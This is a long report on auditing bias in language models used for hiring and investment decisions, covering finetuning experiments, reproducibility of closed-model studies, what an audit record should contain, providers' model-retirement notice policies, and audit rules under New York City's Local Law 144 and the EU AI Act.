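Human labels are expensive, so researchers often use a proprietary model to label the training examples. An open scorer trained on those labels learns the proprietary model's mistakes, including any that are more common for one group. Testing the scorer on more labels from that model won't reveal them.

A similar problem may have affected *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5-mini supplied labels, and OpenAI's newer moderation service then got the best F1 score, 0.891. The study suggests that this score is probably high because OpenAI models did both the labeling and the detection. But OpenAI's older moderation service scored only 0.824, no better than TweetHate, a detector from outside OpenAI, so a shared developer doesn't guarantee a high score.

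An auditor on a small budget can still use a proprietary model to produce some of the training labels, as long as people label the whole test set. The auditor can then measure how far the scorer differs from human judgement for each group.

### Finetuning as an experiment

Researchers can also use finetuning to test a suspected cause of a bias. They train two copies of the same base model on data that differ in one respect, keep everything else the same and repeat the training with several seeds. If the bias differs between the two sets of models by more than it varies between seeds, the difference in the data caused it. Outsiders can't run this test on a closed model's own training, because they have neither its base weights nor its training data.

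Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked whether biases come mainly from pretraining on a huge body of text or from instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. They chose two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose official instruction-tuned versions had opposite biases on some tests. One test measured whether a believable conclusion affects how a model judges a logical argument. On a scale from −1 to 1, the tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the tuned T5 scored 0.50.

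The researchers then finetuned each base model on its own instruction dataset and, separately, on the other model's. They used LoRA and three seeds for each pairing, which gave 12 models. They tested each model for 32 biases. Most were errors of reasoning, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, but they also included stereotyping and favouring one's own group. The researchers scored each bias by comparing the model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to the same question plus a detail meant to trigger the bias.

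Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when there is no grouping. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base and 0.028 by instruction data. Both figures are close to zero, so the base model explained only part of the pattern. In a more detailed comparison of individual scenarios, the scores were 0.066 and 0.034. Both were statistically significant, so the instruction data had some effect too.

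OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining data, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. LoRA may also have limited how much the new data could change the models. Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed both problems with versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two models of similar size, that other developers had fully finetuned. These versions also grouped mainly by base model.

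Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, studied hiring with ten pairs of models, each made up of a base model and the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions and human preferences. The profiles covered 177 occupations and stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. The further training increased the advantages of women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. Across all the instruction-tuned models in the study, women were 13% more likely to get the job than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8% more likely than White ones, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely than others.

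However, qualifications also had little effect on the base models. The further training increased the weight of qualifications by 235% to 352%, compared with 396% for gender and 413% for race. The weight of disability grew by 152%, less than that of any qualification. The models became more sensitive to almost everything in the profile, and their sensitivity to gender and race grew only somewhat more than their sensitivity to qualifications. The gaps between groups did grow, but much of that growth came from the models learning to use the profile at all.

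Wang and colleagues compared models with and without instruction tuning, while Itzhak and colleagues compared two instruction datasets. Their findings are compatible because instruction tuning could make biases much stronger while the base model largely determines which biases appear.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the penalty in the training data, which they could do for only one model family, Olmo 3. Its safety examples mentioned disability almost as often as gender or race (4.6%, against 5.8% and 5.1%). But examples that argued for equal treatment of disabled people were 34% less common than those for gender and 40% less common than those for race. This could explain the penalty, but so could other differences in the data. Researchers could test the explanation by finetuning Olmo 3 with more such examples about disability and checking whether the penalty shrinks.

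Experiments on political and social attitudes have had mixed results. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), finetuning changed models' scores, but whether the training data were political made no particular difference. A researcher who finetuned a model only on partisan articles might therefore attribute to the articles' politics a shift that other texts would also have caused. Comparing the model with a second one finetuned on unrelated text would guard against this mistake.

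By contrast, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) found that it matters whose feedback a model learns from. Models trained on women's feedback were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' feedback scored slightly higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found a strong correlation between the political content of open training data and the resulting models' behaviour. The study did not retrain a model on altered data, so it could not show that the content caused the behaviour.

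### What remains out of reach

An experiment on Olmo can't explain a bias in ChatGPT, because the two were trained on different data. Tests on an open model can suggest which biases to look for in a closed product, but not how large they will be. Every model that Facchini tested favoured elite founders, but some did so more than twice as strongly as others. If an employer runs an open model itself, an auditor can test the exact model that rates applicants, provided the employer also shares its prompts and settings.

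Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data secret. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera name the OLMo family as the only notable exception. Even without the data, auditors can use the weights to examine more than a model's final answers. *FairStress*, a benchmark released in October 2026 by OLMo's developer, Ai2, has a model choose between two people and then gives it an argument for the other one, such as a senior leader's recommendation. Some models changed their choice more readily when the argument favoured one demographic group. Ai2 also compared models at different stages of training and found differences in their internal activity. Such tests can help locate a bias inside a model, but without the training data nobody can trace it to particular texts.

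Some providers let customers finetune a closed model through the API. The customer supplies the examples and gets an identifier for the finetuned model, but the provider keeps the weights. If the provider retires the base model, the finetuned version can no longer run. The customer still has the labelled examples and can use them to train an open model.

A scorer with fixed weights also goes out of date. People invent new slurs and coded insults, and a model trained on older texts may miss them. Hartmann and colleagues accept that this was a good reason for Jigsaw to retrain Perspective. The owner of an open scorer can release a new version under a new number and keep the old one available, so that auditors can run both on the same answers.

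### Costs and licences

Renting a GPU for the models and tasks that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested often costs between $0.50 and $1.50 an hour. At that rate, 100 training runs of five minutes each would cost about $4 to $13. Human labels cost far more. If two people each spend a minute on each of 2,000 answers, the work takes about 67 hours and costs about $1,300 at $20 an hour. An auditor also needs human labels to check a proprietary scorer, so finetuning an open one adds fairly little to the cost. Auditing a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.1 locally is much more expensive because it needs a whole server of GPUs.

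A licence that lets people download a model may not let them share it. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise storing a copy for others to use later, provided the licence permits sharing. Publishing just the adapter avoids copying the base weights, though some licences also set terms for derived models. If the developer then withdraws the base model, people who never downloaded it can't use the adapter.

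Researchers sometimes add restrictions of their own. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of offensive language in Danish, released its finetuning code under a licence that allows only research and content moderation. A company that audits hiring tools for paying clients might not be allowed to use the code.

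## What should a report record about the model and the test?

An auditor can keep a detailed record of the test and the model's answers. Because auditors can't download a closed model, later readers have only this record to examine once the provider retires the model.

Researchers often leave out much of what a report should record. Balloccu and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, surveyed papers that evaluated closed models and found that about 91% reported their prompts, but only 53% provided a code repository. A prompt alone doesn't show which model version and settings the researchers used or how they scored the answers.

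### Trying to rerun published studies

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun published studies from their shared code and data. They searched the 425 articles from ICSE 2024, a leading software-engineering conference, and found 78 that ran experiments with language models. They added seven from a second conference, ASE 2024, that had earned a badge for sharing their materials. Of these 85 studies, 69 used OpenAI's models. The code and data looked complete for 18 of those 69, but only five of the 18 were complete enough to run.

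The team repeated four of the five studies 30 times and the most expensive one 15 times, then checked whether the published figures fell within the range that covered 95% of the new results. No study had all its figures within that range. Two studies had most of their figures within it, and three had most or all of theirs outside it.

Most of the obstacles were unrelated to the use of closed models. Of the 85 studies, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 came with materials too incomplete to repair. Among the 18 that had looked usable, the team found missing scripts, programming errors and software libraries with no stated version. The only obstacle specific to commercial models was that some had been retired, which affected at least four of the 18. Switching to open weights would therefore have made few more of these studies reproducible.

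Many articles also omitted basic facts about the model. Eight of the 85 articles named no specific model, referring only to "ChatGPT" or a "large language model". Fifty reported their prompts, 29 reported the temperature, and 14 reported other settings such as top-p and top-k.

These omissions make the three failures hard to interpret. In one study, GPT-4 had correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other programming languages. When Angermeir and colleagues repeated the study, it translated between about 46% and 55% correctly. But the original article did not name the GPT-4 snapshot, so they had to pick one. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. The gap of at least 24 points could come from the model, the rebuilt software or a mistake in the original study.

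In another case, the article named the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its code did not, and the team used a later version. Only five of the 26 published figures fell within the range of the new results. Because the model was different, the comparison tested replicability and can't show that the original figures were wrong.

The number of repeats matters because results can vary from one run to the next. In one of the two more successful studies, which used GPT-3.5 to look for security flaws in code, the share of warnings that were correct ranged from 50% to 82% between repeats of one prompt. A study that ran that prompt only once could have reported any figure in that range.

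A badge was not a reliable sign that the materials would work. The badges follow rules set by the ACM, a professional association for computing, and reviewers award the "reusable" badge only after examining the materials. A year later, half of the materials with that badge were incomplete, did not run or lacked adequate instructions. Most of the files had apparently not changed since the conferences, so the reviewers may have missed some of the problems.

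Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, reached a similar conclusion from a much larger sample. They checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025, along with any shared materials, for problems in seven areas: code, data, documentation, software environment, versions, model details and access rights. Practices had improved modestly in recent years, but many studies still lacked materials, clear instructions or exact versions. Siddiq and colleagues want to replace the yes-or-no badge with a graded scale.

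Neither survey covers bias audits, so the percentages may not apply to them, but similar gaps do appear in bias audits. Gao, Jiang and Yan's hiring study, for example, listed models without snapshot dates and did not state which service supplied each one.

### A full record

Suppose an auditor gives a hosted model 1,000 pairs of job applications. The two applications in each pair differ only in the applicant's name, which signals group A or group B. The model writes a short assessment of each application, ending with advice on whether to interview the applicant. A second model reads each assessment and labels the advice "interview" or "reject". The table is a full record of this invented audit.

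| Field | Entry in the invented audit | Later question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Requested identifier | model-x-2026-06-01 | Did the auditor request a snapshot or an alias? |
| Returned identifier | model-x-2026-06-01 in all 6,000 responses | Did the service report using another model? |
| Fingerprint | fp_41 in the first two runs, fp_42 in the third | Did the provider change its configuration during the audit? |
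| Date and time | Every request, on 10, 12 and 16 November 2026 | Did the test come before or after a known change? |
| Access route | Provider's own API, paid account, no memory between requests | Could a host, a gateway or earlier chats have affected the answers? |
| System prompt | None sent; any hidden one unknown | Which standing instructions did the auditor add? |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, low reasoning effort, at most 2,000 tokens | Would a rerun with today's defaults be the same test? |
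| Exact prompts | File of all 2,000 prompts, with its hash | Did the wording or the applications change? |
| Repeats and order | Three runs, each in a new random order | How large is the run-to-run noise? |
| Raw outputs | All 6,000 responses, unedited | Would a different analysis give a different result? |
| Failures | First run: 60 refusals, all for B applications; 14 timeouts, sent again | Could the handling of missing answers have created or hidden a gap? |
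| Scoring model | scorer-y-2026-03-15, run on 17 November; its prompt, settings and labels saved | Did the measuring instrument change? |
| Code | Scripts, with the version of every library | Can someone else run the analysis? |

A program can save nearly all of this with each request. The auditor has to fill in only a few fields by hand, such as the access route.

The report should record how the auditor counted failures such as refusals, because this can change which group the model appears to favour. Suppose that in the first run the model recommended interviews for 490 of the 1,000 A applications and 470 of the 1,000 B applications, and refused to assess 60 of the B applications. Counting the refusals as rejections gives rates of 49% for A and 47% for B, a gap of 2 points in favour of A. If the auditor leaves them out, B's rate rises to 470/940, or 50%, which is 1 point higher than A's.

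An auditor can count a model's refusal to assess an application as a rejection or leave it out of the calculation. The right choice depends on what the employer does with the application. The refusal works as a rejection if nobody looks at the application again, but leaving it out is more reasonable if a recruiter reads the application instead. Readers can make either calculation only if the auditor reports refusals separately for each group.

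Facchini had to make a similar decision in the investment audits, where 251 of the 248,400 answers did not follow the required one-line format. In one model's run, these answers were concentrated among founders with minority names or degrees from lower-ranked universities, so discarding them would have exaggerated the preference for elite founders. Facchini used a fixed rule to recover a decision from each of the 251 and published the raw answers. The choice made little difference, since leaving out Claude's badly formatted answers changed its measured preference by at most 0.007 standard deviations. Readers could not check this from the cleaned data alone.

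Exact times can reveal changes within a single run. When Facchini retested Claude in October 2026, the first five rounds of requests took 48 minutes and the next 20 took 18, so the service became about ten times as fast partway through. The date alone would not have shown this change. The times don't show why the service sped up or whether the change affected the answers.

Recording a setting as "default" is not enough, because defaults can change between audits. Facchini set the temperature to 0.7 where the provider allowed it but left most other settings at the providers' defaults. An auditor who can't send every value explicitly can save a dated copy of the documentation that lists the defaults.

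A report should record the same fields for the scoring model as for the audited model, including its exact instructions. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* found that editing a scoring model's prompt can change a study's conclusions even when the answers stay the same. It proposes saving the original outputs, the version of the scorer, the processed records and the summary tables separately. A reader who doubts a published figure can then trace it to the answers behind it.

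Auditors can't always publish everything. Gaebler and colleagues worked with real people's job applications, and a résumé may identify its owner even without a name. An auditor in that position could publish the code, the numerical results and a hash of each prompt, from which nobody can reconstruct the text. The auditor could also give other researchers supervised access to the texts. Invented applications avoid the problem but are somewhat less realistic.

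### What Facchini's first audit saved and lost

The record of Facchini's September 2025 audit was excellent in one respect and inadequate in another. The audit was a pilot study of whether a founder's characteristics affect investment decisions. Facchini developed the theory about how audits go out of date only after the second round of tests, a year later, and so had to rely on a first record that was not planned with that theory in mind.

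The prompts were preserved best. On the day of the test, the program saved every finished prompt to a file, with the names and universities filled in. It did the same in September 2026, and the two files are byte-for-byte identical, so an edited pitch, a misspelled name or an extra space can't explain the change in GPT-4.1's answers. The template and the list of names alone would have been weaker evidence, because a later version of the software might have combined them differently.

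The program had not saved the model names that the APIs returned, so Facchini had to rely on the names requested in its code and on the providers' bills for September 2025. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.1, the number of input tokens billed was within a few per cent of the number in Facchini's records.

This check was not possible for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI's usage history no longer went back to September 2025. Unfortunately, the main evidence that a model changed while its name stayed the same comes from GPT-4.1, and that evidence now depends on the program's code alone. Downloading the bill soon after the test would have provided a second source.

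Saving the returned model name would have strengthened the evidence but not settled what happened. If OpenAI had returned "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" in both years, that would have ruled out an openly reported substitution, but the filters or infrastructure could still have changed. From 2026 on, Facchini saved the returned names, which always matched the requested ones. Even so, Claude's measured bias changed considerably in five weeks under the same returned name.

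Facchini now proposes that every API response should state the requested model, the model that answered and a fingerprint. The auditor would record the prompt text and its hash, the outcome scale, the currency and the rounding rules. Facchini's prompt told the models to round to the nearest thousand euros and avoid multiples of fifty thousand, so a later auditor who dropped that rule might get different amounts from an unchanged model.

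### Checklists and proposals

The reporting checklist with the broadest support among researchers is GUIDE-LLM, which Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026). A core team of ten drafted 29 possible items, which 68 experts rated. After revisions, 80 experts voted on which items to include, and 14 received the required majority of more than two thirds.

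The 14 items include the exact model version, date of access, access route, settings, memory, prompts, system instructions, human validation and code. These cover much of the table above, but conversation transcripts are optional because they did not get enough votes. An auditor could therefore complete the core checklist without saving any answers, and nobody could then rescore the results after the model was retired. The core items also don't mention the returned identifier or fingerprint, so Facchini's first audit could probably have met the model version requirement by reporting only the requested name.

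The experts kept the list short because many of them warned, with good reason, that a long checklist would be a burden and would encourage people to tick boxes without thinking. That is a weak objection to asking for raw outputs in most bias audits, because a program can save them with no extra effort from the researcher. But transcripts of conversations with real people may contain private information, and a checklist for all of behavioural science has to allow for them.

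Michaelov and colleagues propose a checklist with a different purpose. It has three questions:

1. Do the paper's main claims depend on a model behaving in the same way beyond the test itself?
2. If so, is the model clearly identified, known to be stable and available to others?
3. Is there enough information about the model to support the claim?

The answer to the first question depends on how the report words its finding. If it says "Model X favoured group A in our test on 10 November 2026", it describes one event, so the answer is no and the other questions don't apply. The answer is yes if it says "Model X favours group A", which implies that the model will do so again. For a model behind an API, the answer to the second question is then normally no, unless the provider guarantees that the whole system will stay the same. The author has to justify using the model anyway, for example because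 many employers rely on it.

This checklist is good for exposing claims that are too broad, but it is less useful for repeating an audit of a closed model because it doesn't list the details to save. Michaelov and colleagues would let reviewers reject a paper that ignores these issues. That seems reasonable when a paper's conclusions go beyond its evidence, but an audit that dates its results and publishes the model's outputs can be valuable even if the model is unstable.

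*The Moving Target* (2026) supports the narrower wording. It concludes that a trust score should be tied to one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) and one date, and should not be carried over to the next version without measuring again. It recommends a "longitudinal model card" that lists these dated scores. The study did not cover closed APIs, but the case for dating a score is even stronger there because the version itself may be uncertain.

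The position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that the International Conference on Machine Learning require a machine-readable record of the model and settings, along with the probes and rerun script described earlier. The probes would check simple properties, such as whether answers still have the right format or whether the model still refuses certain requests. A bias could change without affecting either property, so an auditor should add some of the matched applications to the probes. The paper also proposes that providers publish machine-readable changelogs, so that a script could compare the date of an audit with every announced change.

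*Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, recommends that psychologists prioritise open models and standardise their reporting. Two of its four authors, Killian McLoughlin and M. J. Crockett, also belonged to the core team behind GUIDE-LLM. Prioritising open models makes sense for a psychologist who needs a tool to label texts and can choose among several, but it can't help an auditor who wants to know how ChatGPT treats job applicants.

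No major journal or conference appears to have made any of these proposals a requirement. GUIDE-LLM has come closest, since a leading journal published it and dozens of researchers endorsed it, but publishing a checklist doesn't oblige a journal's authors to use it. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of only one research venue with a policy on closed models. That venue, ACL Rolling Review, organises peer review for language technology conferences and tells reviewers not to demand comparisons with closed models. The ICML paper found no widely adopted standard for testing whether a hosted model has changed since publication.

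Conferences have adopted badges for shared materials, but the surveys in software engineering show the badges' limits. A stricter but still affordable rule would require someone outside the team to run the code before publication. For four of the five studies that Angermeir and colleagues managed to run, 30 repeats cost only about $30 to $40 per study. Most of the expense would be the reviewer's time.

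### What no record can do

With the full record of the invented audit, a researcher in 2031 could correct a statistical mistake, count the refusals differently or have a new model score the old answers. If people's idea of a fair assessment had changed by then, the researcher could write a new codebook and apply it to all 6,000 responses.

The researcher could not find out how the retired model would have treated applicants from a third group, or the same applicants for a different job. Saved answers cover only the questions asked at the time. An auditor cannot anticipate every later question, but can reduce this problem by including more groups and jobs than the first report needs, and by collecting further answers when the provider announces a shutdown.

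A record also can't prove what the provider ran. The returned identifier, the fingerprint and the changelog all come from the provider, and they can agree even if the provider has changed something that none of them covers. A digital signature on each response would prove only who sent it, not which weights, filters and hidden instructions produced it.

Readers also have to trust the auditor. Depositing the files in a public archive straight after the test shows that they existed by that date, but not that the answers came from the named model. If the model has open weights, a sceptic can run some of the prompts on a stored copy and compare the new answers with the published ones. If the model is closed and has been retired, the best available check is to compare the published answers with any that another team saved from the same model at about the same time.

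## What do providers promise and audit laws require when a model changes?

The provider of a closed model decides how long outsiders can query it and how much warning they get before it is withdrawn. To find out what companies promise, Facchini examined the public documentation and contract terms of five model providers and the host Together AI on 29 October 2026, and coded 43 passages. Stated notice periods ranged from zero to six months. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes.

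The table combines Facchini's findings with more recent entries on the companies' pages. It covers finished models, which companies call "generally available", and leaves out previews.

| Company | Stated minimum notice | Notice given in practice | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1, 6 for GPT-5 and o3 | May update the service; customers may leave if it loses important functions |
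| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 | "Reasonable" notice, with no number of days |
| Anthropic | 60 days | 60 to 62 days since December 2025 | Termination without cause on 30 days' notice |
| Google | None | None for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro | May discontinue any API at any time |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 | No guarantee of stability without a separate order form |

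One person coded the passages in Facchini's analysis with help from a language model, so there is no measure of agreement between coders, although readers can check each passage in the published coding table. The analysis also covers only public terms, and a large employer may be able to negotiate better ones.

### Have providers kept their promises?

In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice period with the actual one, the company gave less notice than it had promised. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of the six it promises. It gave the same notice for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but Facchini found no stated reason.

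The other case is Mistral Large 2411, which Mistral lists as deprecated since 27 February 2026 and retired about three months later, on 31 May. Its *Model lifecycle policy* promises six months' notice. This case is weaker because Facchini read the policy eight months after the deprecation notice, and Mistral may have introduced the six-month rule in between.

Two cases are too few to show that providers usually break their promises. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1. Anthropic has given at least the 60 days it promises for every retirement announced since December 2025, but rarely more. Earlier in 2025, it gave about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3.

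Anthropic also gives each current model an earliest expected retirement date. For Claude Fable 5.1 this is 1 September 2027, a year after its release. An auditor who tests a new Claude model in its first weeks can therefore plan to repeat the test almost a year later. Facchini is right that no notice period lasts a year, but these dates partly make up for this. However, Anthropic calls them tentative, and they don't cover filters or infrastructure.

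Google's users have much less to rely on. On 18 September 2026, Google described its Gemini 2.5 models as "not deprecated" and promised to serve them until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reprints Google's announcements, shows that Google gave notice for two of them on 2 November. Since 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An old audit script that names Gemini 2.5 Pro may still run, but it now measures a different model. Google will also redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December, nine weeks after releasing it and two weeks after giving notice.

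Together AI is more careful about redirects. It redirects requests only if the new model is a modest upgrade of the old one, because it considers a silent redirect to a substantially different model misleading. But its list of modest upgrades includes safety tuning, which could easily change how a model treats different groups. Customers can usually rent a dedicated server for the old version by the minute, so an auditor with a budget can repeat a test after the redirect.

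### Why preserved weights are not enough

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights costs little, but Anthropic still retires models because keeping them ready to answer requests costs much more. It says that this cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

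A stored model doesn't help an auditor who can't send it requests. Repeating Facchini's investment test on a retired Claude model would take 5,400 answers, and only Anthropic could produce them. The auditor would also need the old system prompt, filters and default settings, which the promise does not mention. If Anthropic reopened access to a 2026 model with the filters of 2030, its answers might differ from the original ones even though the weights were the same.

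Preservation keeps later access possible, and Anthropic has provided it once. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying subscribers can still use that model after its retirement on 5 January 2026, and that others can apply for API access. Anthropic intends to approve applications liberally but makes no such promise for other models. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users were fond of its character, a criterion that doesn't identify the models auditors will need.

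A provider could meet auditors' needs without permanent public access by loading a retired model for a few days each year and letting approved researchers rerun their tests. This should cost much less than serving the model all year. OpenAI already offers dedicated capacity for some models after their shutdown date, but customers have to arrange it through the sales team, and the price may be too high for academics.

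### New York City's annual audit

Local Law 144 requires employers and employment agencies in New York City to commission an independent bias audit before they use an automated employment decision tool. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* explains that the term covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling or AI to score, rank, classify or recommend candidates, if the result substantially assists or replaces a human decision. A program that only stores résumés does not count.

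For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's adverse impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The city's rules require separate calculations for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish the results, but the law sets no pass mark.

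The auditor normally uses records of real applicants. Gaebler and colleagues found that ratios calculated from these records cannot separate bias in the model from real differences in qualifications. The ratios have another weakness when the model changes during the year. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply in each half of the year, and the provider switches the tool to a new model on 1 July. The old model selects 500 men and 500 women, and the new one selects 500 men and 350 women.

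Impact ratio for the whole year: (850/2,000) / (1,000/2,000) = 0.85

Impact ratio for the new model: (350/1,000) / (500/1,000) = 0.70

The published ratio would be above the usual warning level of 0.8, while the ratio for the model now in use would be well below it. Auditors could prevent this by calculating a ratio for each model version, but only if the employer had recorded which version rated each applicant.

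An employer can rely on an audit for a year, even if the model changes during that time. An employer that had a tool based on Gemini 3.7 Flash audited in September 2026 could still cite the audit the next summer, even though Google replaced the model within weeks. The law requires the employer to publish the date it began using the tool, but not the name of the model inside.

Enforcement has been weak even without this complication. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, according to DLA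 Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

According to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the recommendations. But a regulator that struggles to learn whether an employer uses AI is unlikely to notice that a provider has replaced the model. A rule about changed models would probably have to require employers to report the change.

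### The EU's rules on changed systems

The EU AI Act treats AI for recruitment as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the resulting duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem* (2026) reports.

Most of the duties will fall on the company that puts the AI system on the market, which the Act calls the "provider". In hiring, this is usually the seller of the screening software rather than the company that trained the language model. Before selling the system, the seller has to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. For hiring systems, it can normally do this without an outside body.

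The seller must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts.

Suppose a seller built its software on GPT-4.1 and must move to another model before January 2027. Under these rules, it would probably need a new assessment if it had planned only for GPT-4.1 and the new model made the system less accurate or less fair. It might not need one if the first assessment had already set out how the seller would test and approve replacement models. The exception seems sensible because it rewards sellers for planning ahead, but a vague plan could also let them avoid new assessments.

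The definition does not depend on who made the change. If OpenAI added a filter to a model without changing its name, that could in principle also be a substantial modification of the hiring software. But the seller might never find out about the filter, and so would not know that an assessment was due.

Article 72 could help with such cases because it requires the seller to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use. This post-market monitoring suits a changing model better than New York's annual audit does, but the Act doesn't require tests with matched applications or set how often the seller must test. A seller that tracked only overall accuracy could miss a new gap between groups.

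Under Article 25, an employer takes on the seller's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts its own name on one, or turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool. The seller and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access that the seller needs.

Facchini points out that these rules leave the language model under its provider's control and appear to set no notice period for changes to it. The written agreement would be the obvious place to set one, but the standard terms Facchini examined contain no such clause. Sellers would have to negotiate it, and a small software company has little power to negotiate with Google.

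### Who is responsible in the United States?

Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the audit, even if another company built the tool. Under American discrimination law, the company that sold the tool may also be liable. In 2024 a federal court in California accepted that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, could be liable as an "agent" of the employers that used its software. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a judge in the case ruled that Workday must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

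These rulings allow the claims to proceed but do not establish that the software discriminated. They also leave open what happens when a seller like Workday builds on another company's language model. An applicant might win against the employer and the seller while the provider that changed the model faces no claim.

Some states have added their own rules. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell people when they use it. It does not require a bias audit.

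California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, do not require an audit either, but if an applicant sues, the evidence can include whether the employer tested for bias, how well and how recently. An audit of a model that the employer no longer uses would presumably count for less. The regulations also require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, which is useful because a case may come to court long after the provider has retired the model.

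### Evidence anchoring

According to Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring, how long an audit can serve as evidence depends on whether the bias belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model.

An employer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers controls the changes, so an audit remains valid until the employer alters something. If the employer uses a closed model, the provider controls the changes. If many models share a bias because they were trained on similar data, the theory predicts that the bias will survive when the provider replaces the model, while the audit will no longer describe the model in use. The employer would then be defending its current model with evidence about an earlier one that may no longer be available. Facchini calls such evidence "misanchored".

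The investment experiments fit this prediction because the preference for elite universities appeared in every run but varied in size and form. But Facchini developed the theory only after the first two of the three rounds, so the comparisons between 2025 and 2026 illustrate it more than they test it. The experiments also cover only one of the theory's four combinations, a shared bias in models that someone else controls.

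Facchini proposes two ways to make audits useful again. Auditors could test a whole class of models instead of one. Alternatively, regulators could give employers more control by requiring notice periods, stable versions and a record in every response of which model produced it.

### Can an audit cover a whole class of models?

An audit of a class of models would test a provider's successive models for the same bias. Facchini argues that if the bias appeared in all of them, the finding would outlast any single model.

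The racial gaps that Gao and colleagues measured are a problem for this idea. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, GPT-4o mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap, with an estimate of 0.14 points in favour of Black names. An auditor who treated them as one class would get an average of

(2.12 − 0.61 − 0.14)/3 ≈ 0.46 points in favour of White names,

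which describes none of the three. An auditor who had tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo and expected its bias to persist would have looked for discrimination against the wrong group.

One clear exception disproves a claim about every model in a class, so GPT-3.5 Turbo alone is enough to cast doubt on such a claim. An auditor could exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo by defining the class as models released since 2024, but would have known to do so only after testing the later models.

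Class audits look more promising for gender, because the models in both studies mostly favoured women, although the size of the bias ranged from 0.18 to 5.80 points in the hiring study. The most stable bias was the preference for elite universities, but discrimination law does not cover where someone studied.

A class audit also cannot establish that a bias will persist in a future model, so someone still has to test the new model. Results from older models are useful for deciding what to test first, but an employer should not be able to cite them as proof that a new model is fair.

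### A version record in every response

Facchini's easiest proposal to carry out is probably to record the model and its fingerprint in every API response. The provider's software has to keep track of where it sends each request, and the record need not reveal weights, filters or anything else that would help an attacker.

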